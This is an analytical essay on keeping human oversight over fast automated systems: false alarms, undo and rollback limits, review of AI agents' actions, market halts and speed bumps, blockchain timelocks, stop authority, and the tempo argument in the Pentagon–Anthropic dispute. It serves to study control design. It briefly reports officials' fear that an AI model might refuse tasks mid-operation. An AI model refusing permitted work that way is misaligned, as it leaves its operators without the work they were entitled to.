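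Officials knew within about three minutes that there was no missile. At 8:12 they cancelled the alert, which stopped further broadcasts but did not notify people who had already received it. They posted a correction on social media at 8:20, and a correction reached phones at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert. A missile from North Korea would have arrived in about 20 minutes. The Federal Communications Commission, the American communications regulator, found that the state agency had no procedure for correcting a false alert, so staff had to work out during the emergency what kind of correction to send and how. The state later required two people to send an alert and prepared a correction that staff can send within seconds. The prepared correction would have helped more that morning, because about 35 of the 38 minutes passed after officials knew the alert was false.

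### When acting first pays

A company that can undo an action still has to decide whether the machine should take it before asking. Let *p* be the share of alarms that are false, *c* the cost of a wrong action until someone reverses it, and *L* the extra loss from waiting for approval during a real attack. Acting first is cheaper when

*p* × *c* < (1 − *p*) × *L*,

which is the same as *p* < *L*/(*c* + *L*). The Japanese railways' braking rule is a case of this in which *c* is tiny.

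If wrongly isolating a server costs $15,000 and waiting during a real attack costs $200,000, acting first costs less on average than waiting until about 93 per cent of alarms are false (200,000/215,000), or about 13 false alarms for each real one. For a factory, where a needless stop costs $300,000, the limit is 40 per cent. In the table, waiting during a real attack always costs $200,000, and a server costs $5,000 for each hour offline.

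| Wrong action | Cost until someone reverses it | Acting first pays while false alarms stay below |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating a laptop for an hour | $100 | 99.95% |
| Isolating a server for three hours | $15,000 | 93% |
| Isolating the same server for a day | $120,000 | 62.5% |
| Stopping a factory | $300,000 | 40% |

The two server rows differ only in how soon someone reconnects the server. Slow review therefore makes each mistake more harmful and weakens the case for letting the AI act alone.

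*L* covers only the part of an attack's damage that the delay causes. If an analyst at a desk can answer in five minutes, the intruder may do only $10,000 of extra damage in that time. The limit for a three-hour server outage then falls from 93 to 40 per cent, and it is often better to ask first. Companies that justify automatic action by quoting the full cost of a breach overstate *L*.

Repeated false alarms can make acting first cost more than it saves. The detector in the earlier example, on a network of 10,000 machines, raised 365 false alarms a year and caught five real intrusions. If all the machines were laptops, the false alarms would cost $36,500 a year and acting first would save $1 million. If they were all servers, the false alarms would cost about $5.5 million. An attacker who can fake alarms can also push a company past its limit. For the server, 14 fake alarms per real attack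 are enough. Undoing an action can also fail. If one reconnection in 200 goes wrong, 365 false alarms will cause about two longer outages a year.

False alarms also lead staff to exempt the machines that cause trouble or turn the automatic action off. *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported in 2014 that the American retailer Target had disabled a feature that would have deleted malicious software automatically. When criminals broke in during late 2013, the security system raised alerts, but staff judged that they did not need immediate follow-up, and the criminals stole about 40 million card numbers. Target said it dealt with a vast number of events each week. That doesn't prove that false alarms caused the decision not to follow up immediately, but a team with so many alerts had little reason to think these were different.

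To apply the rule, a company also needs to know *p*, which it can learn only by finding out which past alarms were false. Without reviewing the isolations, it can't know whether the machine should still be making them.

### What nobody can undo

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for undoing an action exactly. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, whoever undoes the action must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. They used these conditions to sort 536 tools that AI agents can call, such as programs that edit files or send payments.

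| Class | Tools | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 333 | Act |
| Restorable | 31 | Act, then notify |
| Compensable at a known cost | 18 | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| Hard to recover | 39 | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | 115 | Never act alone |

Of the 203 tools that change anything, 115 fall into the irreversible class, and only 31 fully qualify for review afterwards. These labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI help. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, again mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, half of his labels matched the drafts, and nearly all the rest moved the tool to a class that is harder to undo. The count also doesn't show how often agents use each tool, and an agent may edit a thousand files for every payment it makes.

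Death is the clearest example of harm that a later review can't undo. After a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado, nothing could be done for the crew, and the inquiry could only make later mistakes less likely. If a machine's mistakes kill people, letting it act first has to be justified by what would happen if it waited, not by the chance to review its actions afterwards.

People can sometimes make leaked information worthless, for example by changing a stolen password, but a patient can't replace a leaked medical history. YoloFS therefore prompts the user before an agent reads a secret, but lets the agent change files freely.

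Actions that other people have built on are harder to spot because the undo appears to work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the earlier snapshot erased the colleague's work every time. Software that compared the original, the agent's version and the latest version removed only the agent's edit. When both had changed the same line, it left the decision to a person. In a version control system, the usual undo command removed the colleague's later version and kept the agent's. Traders had a similar problem when exchanges cancelled thousands of trades after the crash of May 2010, because some traders had already made other trades that depended on the cancelled ones.

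Rollback can also bring back things people removed on purpose. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, describes restores that repeat an effect or revive a permission that should have lapsed. If a company disables a dismissed employee's account in the morning and then rolls its login system back to the previous night, the account works again.

### Will anyone review a success?

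Reviewing actions afterwards removes the delay condition but not the volume condition, because reviewers still need time to understand each action. They also have less reason to do the reviews, because skipping one doesn't hold up the work or prompt complaints, as it would if the machine needed approval in advance.

A good result also makes people less critical of the decision behind it. In experiments published in 1988, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave people descriptions of medical decisions and gambles that differed only in how they turned out. People rated a decision as better when it turned out well, even though the decision-maker had the same information either way. Reviewers will therefore probably approve an agent's action if it deleted the right folder by luck.

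Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy*, an opinion article on cyber security, argues that people should set boundaries and check outcomes, because an analyst who approves automated decisions without context provides no real oversight. The same analyst could approve outcomes just as carelessly. Reviewers of code written by AI agents were judging finished work, and over time they approved more of it and commented less. The tests of Atomix, YoloFS and UndoBench measure whether software and agents can reverse actions, not how often people review them.

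The most reliable way to get people to review an action is to make it expire unless they do. For example, a laptop's isolation from the network could end after an hour unless an analyst extends it. Staging files works similarly, because changes don't take effect until the user accepts them. A hurried user may still accept the whole batch unread, but careful review takes much less time because the user makes one decision about actual changes instead of hundreds about obscure commands.

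An organisation can also cap the number of unreviewed actions so that an agent can't keep outpacing its reviewers. If the agent must stop when 500 actions are waiting and staff review 400 a day, it can still take up to 500 actions in a minute during an emergency, but over a month it can't average much more than 400 a day. The cap must exclude actions that are dangerous to stop, because otherwise an attacker could use up the allowance and then attack while the agent is blocked.

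Reviewing a random sample is more realistic when there are many actions. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a week and 1 per cent are mistakes, a careful review of 300 will find at least one mistake 95 per cent of the time. Staff then have to search the other 9,700 for the same error and fix it while it can still be undone. Samples are unlikely to catch rare disasters. If only one of the 10,000 actions is harmful, the sample will miss it 97 per cent of the time.

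Regulators can require the records that a review needs. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and according to Nannini and colleagues, a technical standard still in draft will cover both logging and human oversight. Somebody still has to read the logs. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that regulators who check only intermittently lack the tools to oversee agents and step in when necessary.

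American nuclear plants have a stricter rule. They must report an unplanned reactor trip to the regulator within four hours and send a written account within 60 days, even if the automatic system worked correctly. Plants can meet this rule because a reactor typically trips less than once a year. An agent that takes thousands of actions a day would need the same rule only for a few of them, such as isolating a server or deleting live data.

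## Can events be slowed until people catch up?

A speed bump is a delay deliberately built into a system. Unlike undoing an action afterwards, it can give people time before the action takes effect. It can also make acting fast less profitable. Most of the evidence comes from share trading, because programs trade in millionths of a second and exchanges have tried several kinds of delay since a crash in 2010.

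### The crash of 6 May 2010

American share prices plunged on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the agencies that regulate American futures and shares. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) analyses the trading records behind part of that account.

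The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Worries about Greece's debts had made traders cautious, and by 2:30 p.m. the value of waiting orders to buy E-Minis had fallen from almost $6 billion to $2.65 billion. Two minutes later, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes. The same seller had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, with people entering some of the orders by hand, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), which reprints the official summary.

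Trading volume was a poor guide to how many people wanted to buy. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the first contracts and soon sold them on, often to one another. In one 15-second burst they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than before. Total trading in that burst was about 55,000 contracts, and 9 per cent of that is about 5,000, so contracts passing back and forth raised the program's sales target by thousands.

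| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the contracts they had built up, and the E-Mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | Contracts pass rapidly between high-frequency traders, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and starts to rise |
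| 2:51 | The program finishes selling |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not match them, according to the Institute for Financial Markets (2011). Five seconds is too short for anyone to work out why a market is falling, but it gave trading programs time to reset and buyers time to send orders. The original seller sold its remaining contracts, about 40,000, while the price rose. One event can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, since the price might have risen anyway. But Kirilenko and colleagues think exchanges should use such pauses more often, followed by an auction, because nobody can then profit by trading a moment ahead of everyone else.

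They also conclude that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. American prosecutors later said that Navinder Sarao, a British trader, had also contributed by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016.

While the E-Mini recovered, trading in many individual shares got worse. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop after a sharp price move so that people could check what was happening. Those people had to decide whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether some disaster had occurred they had not heard about. Many firms withdrew. Some traded by hand but could follow only a few shares, because volume had risen almost tenfold. With so few buyers left, some orders to sell at any price were filled at placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, and shares sold for a penny.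 Others sold for as much as $100,000.

The firms' pauses gave people time to think, but each firm paused on its own while the market kept trading. The E-Mini pause stopped everyone at once, so nobody had to trade in a market that others had left.

The SEC told Congress that month that, after the close, the exchanges had agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60 per cent away from the 2:40 price. Someone who had sold a $40 share got it back if the sale price was $15, but not if it was $17. Traders told investigators that not knowing which trades would stand had affected their willingness to trade. The cancellation rule would have helped more if they had known it beforehand.

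### Halts and price bands

The market-wide halts that existed in 2010 did not start, because after 2:30 p.m. only a 20 per cent fall in the Dow Jones index would have triggered them, and the index fell by about 9 per cent at most. Within weeks, exchanges began to pause trading in any S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent in five minutes. Price bands later replaced this rule. For most large companies, the band extends 5 per cent either side of the average price over the previous five minutes, according to Charles Schwab's *What Are Stock Market Circuit Breakers?*. A share that has averaged $40 can trade only between $38 and $42, and if its price stays at either limit for 15 seconds, trading halts for five minutes.

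Price bands catch sudden jumps better than steady falls. A share that loses 1 per cent a minute is only about 2.5 per cent below its five-minute average, so it never reaches the edge of the band. Bands can also leave a seller in a hurry with no permitted buyer, although trading has not halted. This happens when the highest bid drops below the band while the lowest asking price stays inside it. The *LULD 2025 Annual Report*, from the LULD Plan, which runs the bands, counts these cases as "straddle states".

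Revised market-wide halts deal with steady falls in share prices. If the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close, all American share trading stops for 15 minutes, and it stops again at 13 per cent. These two halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. A fall of 20 per cent closes the market until the next day.

The bands performed badly on 24 August 2015, when fears about China's economy hit markets worldwide. There were more than 1,000 halts in 327 exchange-traded products, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*. Most of these products are funds that hold a basket of shares. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. This is unsafe when some of those shares have not opened or have halted. A fund could also reopen far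 too low after a halt, then halt again when its rebound hit the top of a new band. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that the SEC found opening procedures and trading rules made the day worse. Exchanges have since changed how they reopen halted shares.

The market-wide halts had their first real test under the new rules in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

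| Date | Halt began | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 7.6% down |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.5% down |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12% down |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 5.2% down |

*Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concludes that the halts worked as intended and seem to have calmed the market without doing harm. The group consisted of the exchanges, advised by large trading and investment firms, so it was judging its own members' rules. On three of the four days the index closed lower than it was when the halt began. That doesn't refute the report's conclusion, because the news was bad, and a halt can give people time to absorb bad news but can't make it better. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices swung more and trading cost more just after each reopening, but that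 buyers also returned, especially for the shares that had fallen most.

On 16 March the halt came one second after the market opened, before most shares in the index had finished their opening auctions. People had 15 minutes to think, but few current prices to go on. The MWCB Working Group still recommended allowing halts this early.

The S&P 500 fell sharply after President Trump announced high tariffs in April 2025, but it never fell 7 per cent below the previous close, so there was no market-wide halt. Exchanges often halted trading in single shares, with more than 80,000 unscheduled auctions worldwide on 7 April, compared with fewer than 1,000 in January, according to BMLL's *The Trump Effect*. These figures don't show whether the halts helped. On the morning of 7 April, a false report that the tariffs would be delayed lifted the S&P 500 by about 8 per cent in minutes before it fell back.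 Market-wide halts are triggered only by falls, so they did not apply to this rise.

The protection can fail too. On 3 June 2024, a fault in the software that publishes the price bands caused trading halts in dozens of shares. Class A shares in Berkshire Hathaway, normally worth more than $600,000 each, sold for about $185 until the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in them. The exchange later cancelled the trades.

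### Making speed worth less

Halts interrupt fast trading, but some market designers want to make speed less profitable all the time. Most stock exchanges process orders one by one as they arrive, so a trader who is a millionth of a second faster can take the whole profit from a piece of news.

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied brief gaps between the price of E-Mini futures in Chicago and that of a New York fund that tracks the same index. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, but the profit from each one hardly changed. Traders were spending heavily to capture the same profit sooner. One firm laid a new cable between the cities, reportedly for $300 million, to save three milliseconds on a round trip.

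One proposal is frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange would collect orders for, say, 100 milliseconds and then match them all at one price. Suppose one trader gets news 100 microseconds before the rest. In a continuous market, that trader wins every time. In a batch auction, the lead matters only if the news arrives in the last 100 microseconds before the orders are matched, which happens about once in 1,000 times. Otherwise, several traders react in the same batch and compete on price. If a $40.00 share is suddenly worth $40.05, they bid it up to nearly $40.05, so the seller gets nearly all of the extra five cents.

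IEX, which became an American exchange in 2016, uses a simpler method. Every incoming order passes through a coil of about 38 miles of optical fibre. The coil delays the order by roughly 300 microseconds, and the rest of the route brings the delay to 350. IEX receives prices from other exchanges without this delay. Suppose an investor has an order on IEX to buy halfway between the best prices elsewhere, $40.00 and $40.02, and those prices drop by ten cents. A fast trader could sell to the investor at $40.01 if the order arrived before IEX registered the change, but the coil gives IEX time to move the investor's price to $39.91 first.

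Neither design gives a person time to approve an order, since nobody can read one and answer in a tenth of a second. But both designs can reduce what slow traders lose to fast ones. An exchange that held an auction every ten minutes could let people approve each order, but traders would wait five minutes on average, even in an emergency.

Trials of speed bumps have given mixed results. A 2018 study by Edwin Hu, an economist at the SEC, found no harm to the wider market, and some signs of improvement, when IEX became an exchange with a speed bump. In 2015 TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange, introduced a different delay, which held back orders that would trade immediately by one to three milliseconds but let traders who had posted prices withdraw them at once. Chen, Foley and colleagues found that this protected the traders posting prices on Alpha but raised costs on other Canadian exchanges, while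 researchers at the Bank of Canada found no effect on costs across the market. The Alpha design is easier to abuse than a delay for everyone, because traders can post attractive prices and cancel them when they see a large order coming.

There is less evidence on batch auctions. Cboe, an exchange company, has held auctions lasting up to a tenth of a second in Europe since 2015, but traders there can also use continuous markets. The Taiwan Stock Exchange matched most orders in batches every five seconds until it switched to continuous trading in March 2020.

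### Waiting for a change to take effect

Delays can last much longer when the action is a change to the rules. A timelock makes an approved change wait for a fixed period before it takes effect. Timelocks are common in services that run on a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly. These services are programs that hold their users' money, so whoever can change the program can usually take the money, and the theft is hard to reverse.

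Compound, a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain, lets people who hold its tokens propose and vote on changes. An approved change waits at least two days and lapses if nobody carries it out within the next 14 days. The proposer can cancel it while it waits, and anyone can cancel it if the proposer no longer holds enough tokens. Changes to the waiting period must also wait, because otherwise an attacker could first set the period to zero.

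During those two days, users who dislike a change can withdraw their money without persuading anyone, though a user who is away for a week gets no protection.

Beanstalk, another service on Ethereum, had an emergency rule that let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal with no wait after the vote, provided the proposal was at least a day old. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed about $1 billion through a flash loan, which the borrower has to repay within the same transaction. In that one transaction, the attacker used the money to gain enough votes, approved a proposal to hand over the service's funds, and repaid the loan. Beanstalk lost about $182 million. The proposal had been public for a day, but it was easy to ignore because its author had little voting power then. A delay after the vote would have given users a much clearer warning.

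### The theft from The DAO

The best-known rescue relied on a delay that was not designed to catch thieves. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, and in May 2016 it raised about $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency. Members could withdraw their share by moving it to a new fund, called a child, but the program sent the ether before recording the withdrawal. On 17 June an attacker exploited this by requesting the same share repeatedly before the record changed, and moved about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million, into a child fund.

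The DAO's rules kept ether in a new child fund for at least 27 days, to give it time to gather members. While the attacker waited, volunteers used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether to safety. Developers also wrote an update that would have frozen the stolen ether, but abandoned it after researchers found that attackers could use the update to clog the network. On 20 July, most of the people who ran Ethereum's computers adopted another update, which moved the ether to a program that paid refunds to investors.

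Many users objected because they had been told that the program's code was the whole agreement, and they feared that a majority able to take back a thief's ether could also take anyone else's. Voters heavily favoured the update in an informal vote beforehand, but they held only about 5% of all ether. Some opponents kept running the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, in which the attacker still had the coins.

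The delay saved the money only because someone noticed the theft within hours and enough people then agreed to change the system that recorded it. If the child fund had let the attacker withdraw the ether at once, the attacker could have spread it across many accounts and exchanged it for other currencies before anyone had agreed on a remedy.

### When a delay does harm

Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes if the main index fell 5 per cent and closed the market for the day if it fell 7. On 7 January, the index hit the first limit about 12 minutes after the opening and the second within a couple of minutes of reopening. Regulators suspended the rule that night. The limits were only two points apart, so anyone still holding shares after the pause could see that they might soon be unable to sell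 until the next day. The American limits are at least six points apart. The MWCB Working Group rejected lowering the first to 5 per cent because earlier limits had been too low.

Evidence is divided on whether traders rushed to trade before the market halts of March 2020. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that prices seemed to fall faster as they approached the limit that triggers a halt. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. Both could be right, because a few sellers can push the price down a long way if buyers are waiting for the halt.

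A delay can also hold up an urgent repair. In September 2021, Compound's voters approved a change containing a mistake that gave some users far too many tokens. Nobody caught the mistake during the vote or the two-day wait before the change took effect. The repair then had to go through the same process, which took about a week, while users collected tokens worth tens of millions of dollars. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said that nobody had the power to switch off the payments.

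Activity can also move to places without the delay. In August 2015, E-Mini futures stopped falling before the market opened because they had reached their 5 per cent limit. The largest fund that follows the S&P 500 had no such limit at that hour and fell further, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). IEX protects investors who use it, but it handles only a few per cent of American share trading, and other exchanges still reward speed. Price bands avoid this problem during the trading day because they apply on every American exchange. The problem is harder to avoid between countries, or between blockchain services that users can leave within minutes.

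### Stopping quickly and restarting slowly

In many of these systems, one person or a simple automatic rule can stop the process at once, but restarting it or giving it wider powers takes longer and needs several people. This is because a needless stop usually does less harm than a wrong restart, and people can decide about the restart when they have more time.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026), a paper on the control of AI, collects older examples of stop authority. Any worker on a Toyota production line can stop it, and nobody may punish them for doing so. Before a rocket launch, each station reports in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the launch. The paper also argues that a stop authority nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". Similarly, the MWCB Working Group recommended that the exchanges require important trading firms to take part in a test halt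 every year.

Suppose five people share control of a system and each has a 50 per cent chance of being reachable at any moment. If any one of them can stop it, somebody is available 97 per cent of the time. If three must agree to restart it, enough of them are available only half the time. Requiring three also protects against stolen passwords. If there is a 2 per cent chance that an attacker has any given person's password, the chance that the attacker has at least three is about 1 in 13,000.

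As with a reactor's four sensor channels, this holds only if the five are independent. Ronin, a blockchain used by an online game, required five of nine keys to approve a withdrawal. In March 2022, attackers got four keys from one company, Sky Mavis, and used an old permission to obtain a fifth signature, so the nine keys gave little more protection than that company's security. The attackers took about $600 million, and Ronin did not discover the theft for six days.

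Letting many people stop a system also increases downtime from mistaken stops. If 20 people each stop it by mistake once a year and every restart takes two days, it will be down for 40 days a year. Designers can reduce this downtime by making it easier to resume with the old limits than to widen them. In the online shop whose AI agent refunds customers, any employee might be able to stop the agent, and one manager could restart it with the same £50 limit after reading why someone stopped it. Raising the limit could require approval from the head of customer service and a second person, and take effect two days later.

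The shop would also need to decide what keeps running during a stop. Compound has an emergency guardian that can block new loans immediately, but lifting the block takes a vote. The guardian can't prevent users from repaying loans or withdrawing deposits, so misuse of the power can't trap their money. It could not stop the faulty token payments of 2021, and Compound had no other quick way to stop them.

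## Does a fast opponent force everyone to be as fast?

A stock exchange can pause trading because every trader on it has to obey. Nobody can impose a pause on two hostile armies, so each must consider what happens if it slows down and the other doesn't. The tempo argument is the claim that an opponent who acts at machine speed leaves others no choice but to remove human approval too. It rests on four premises:

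1. In some contests, the side that acts sooner wins.
2. When machines do the rest of the work, human approval is the slowest step.
3. The opponent is willing to remove human approval.
4. The slower side can't absorb the first loss and respond afterwards.

If all four hold, keeping approval means losing. Advocates usually state the first three and take the fourth for granted.

The essay in The Cipher Brief makes the argument most directly, saying that keeping full human control against an opponent operating at machine speed "guarantees we lose before we can control anything". But it limits the claim to one class of decisions, mainly in cyber defence, and argues that people should keep making most others, such as those in planning, intelligence and logistics. It also warns that full autonomy without enough testing risks catastrophic errors.

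An earlier and more official version of this argument came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised the US president and Congress and reported in 2021. NSCAI's *Final Report* calls it "an invitation to disaster" for people to face opponents operating at machine speed without AI of their own, because they could not keep up with drone swarms, missiles or AI-enabled cyber attacks. This supports giving people AI assistance, which is a much weaker conclusion than removing the need for their approval.

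NSCAI's chapter on weapons, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, calls explicit human approval of every step in an attack "neither realistic nor desirable", partly because such a rule could push commanders towards less precise, unguided weapons. It would still have a person approve a class of actions by authorising the attack on a target or group of targets, after which the machine may complete the remaining steps.

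### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the tempo argument became part of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over the company's Claude models. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to let it be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

In a podcast reported in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said he wanted more autonomy for drone swarms and underwater vehicles because rivals such as China could do the same. He described a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond, too little time for an operator to identify the target by eye. He said that intercepting it automatically in space would carry little risk, and that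 nobody could object to a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers. Anthropic offered exceptions for some of his scenarios, but he rejected that approach because he could not predict every use of AI over the next 20 years.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive accepted that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence. He objected that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to run them, that without proper oversight the weapons can't be relied on to show the judgement of trained troops, and that the guardrails they need don't yet exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. Amodei supported partially autonomous weapons such as those used in Ukraine, and said that, to the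 company's knowledge, the two restrictions had not slowed the military's adoption of its models.

The two sides dispute what Amodei said when Michael asked him about a missile attack on the United States. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, people familiar with the administration said he told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during such an attack. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said that every version of its proposed contract allowed missile defence. Michael's own account of the offered exceptions supports the company's claim about the contract. He also told Pirate Wires, a news site, that Anthropic was open to automation in space-based missile defence.

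So the two sides disagreed about whether a supplier could rule out a whole class of weapons and then add exceptions, or whether the military should have a general permission limited only by law. They did not disagree about the case in which speed matters most. Fortune (2026) reported that a Pentagon spokesman said the Pentagon did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. But Michael told CBS News that the Pentagon would never promise a company in writing that it would be unable to defend itself, and that it had to prepare for what China was doing.

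Michael also worried that the software might refuse a task in the middle of a fight. That is a good reason not to depend on one supplier, but it applies equally to software that only advises people.

On 3 March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. In August a federal court in California ruled for the company on one designation, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against it for speaking publicly (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. It found it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during operations, even if Anthropic had no hostile intent (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, and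 the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). These rulings concern procurement and free speech, and don't settle whether a fast opponent makes autonomous weapons necessary.

### Testing the premises

Speed decides some contests, such as the last seconds before a missile reaches a ship. In others, accurate decisions matter more. Suppose a battery has 20 interceptors that never miss and faces 50 objects, of which 10 are warheads and 40 are decoys. If it fires at the first 20 objects it sees, it will destroy four warheads on average. A slower system that has time for only 12 shots, but aims three-quarters of them at warheads, will destroy nine.

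A fast reaction can also become a weakness if the opponent learns to trigger it. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that opponents will exploit autonomous weapons with false inputs, corrupted training data and electronic warfare. Network defenders face the same problem when attackers provoke them into shutting down their own systems.

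Whether human approval is the slowest step depends on how long the other steps take. NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* describes targeting as a process in which data passes from a sensor through a series of people to a weapon that can fire. Suppose those people need 20 minutes to pass on and interpret the data, a commander needs two to approve the strike, and the missile flies for eight. Removing the commander's approval would cut the total from 30 minutes to 28. Using software to cut the first 20 minutes to one would reduce the total to 11, and approval would still take less time than the missile's flight. Automating the steps before approval therefore saves far more time and leaves a person to decide whether to strike.

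Approval does become the slowest step when the action itself is almost instant, as in cyber defence. The Cipher Brief's essay adds that a reviewer who can't check the machine's reasoning makes the system slower but no safer. It compares this to Microsoft's use of American "digital escorts", who entered changes to government computer systems on behalf of engineers in China. The escorts were less skilled than the engineers and often did not understand the changes, according to a 2025 investigation by ProPublica. The essay recommends either slowing or narrowing the system until review is possible, or admitting that it is autonomous and designing controls to match. The first option keeps human approval, so the failure of hurried approval is not by itself a reason to remove it.

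Evidence about opponents' intentions is thinner. The essay says that opponents *might* not accept the limit of human speed, but ends by saying that they are not waiting. NSCAI noted that China exports armed drones whose maker advertises autonomous strikes, and that Russia and China have published no equivalent of the American directive on autonomous weapons. But an advertisement is weak evidence of how an army fights, and either country may have secret rules that require human approval.

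In cyber defence, some attacks were too fast for human approval long before AI. But Marcus Hutchins's point that patches were available months earlier also applies to the fourth premise, because a defender who has made an attack less damaging can respond more slowly.

### A two-player example

A simple game shows how much that matters. Two countries each choose whether to keep human approval ("wait") or remove it ("go fast"). The numbers below are invented payoffs for one country, where higher is better. The other country faces the same choice.

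| | Opponent waits | Opponent goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 4 | 0 |
| Go fast | 3 | 2 |

A country that goes fast alone gets 3, which is less than the 4 it would get if both waited, because it takes on the risk of accidents and of a war it didn't want. If it waits while the other goes fast, it gets nothing. Let *p* be the chance that the opponent goes fast. Waiting is worth 4(1 − *p*) on average, and going fast is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*. Waiting is better when

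4 − 4*p* > 3 − *p*,

which means when *p* is below one third.

Neither country gains by attacking a patient opponent, but suspicion can still make both go fast. If each thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the other has removed approval, going fast is worth 2.6 on average and waiting is worth 2.4. Both then go fast and get 2 each, when they would have got 4 each if both had waited. This can happen even if neither had removed approval at the start, so an unsupported claim that an opponent has already done so can help to make it true.

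Changing one number can change the answer completely.

| Version | Waiting is better when the chance that the opponent goes fast is |
|---|---|
| Original | Under one third |
| A country that waits and is attacked gets 1 instead of 0 | Under one half |
| It gets 2.5 instead of 0 | Anything, so always |
| Original, but a country that goes fast alone gets 5 instead of 3 | Nothing, so never |
| The same, but unreliable machines cost anyone who goes fast 1.5 | Under one half |

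A country gets the 2.5 by becoming harder to hurt, for example by dispersing its aircraft, hiding its missiles or keeping spare communication links. It then does better by waiting even if the opponent is certain to go fast, so the tempo argument fails.

When a lone fast player gets 5, the tempo argument succeeds. Each player does better by going fast, whatever the other does, so both go fast and get 2 instead of the 4 they would get if both waited. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because a country certain that its opponent will wait still does best by going fast.

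Amodei's objection corresponds to the last row. If autonomous weapons often fail or hit the wrong people, speed is worth less, and a country may do better to wait even though speed would otherwise win. This reason for waiting weakens as the weapons become more reliable, which is consistent with his view that they may one day be critical.

The game leaves out the useful option of automating only defence. A gun that fires at incoming missiles makes its owner harder to hurt without threatening anyone who doesn't attack. A shield covering a whole country can seem more threatening, because an opponent that relies on retaliation may fear that the shield's owner could strike first and then block the response.

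Some precautions are worth taking even if the opponent doesn't agree to them. Breaking Defense reports that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the Hoover Institution ran a tabletop game about collisions between uncrewed vehicles. Participating experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules for drones and uncrewed ships even if China refused them or broke them. Avoiding accidental collisions helps the side that does it, just as waiting does in the version where the victim gets 2.5.

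### Accidental war at machine speed

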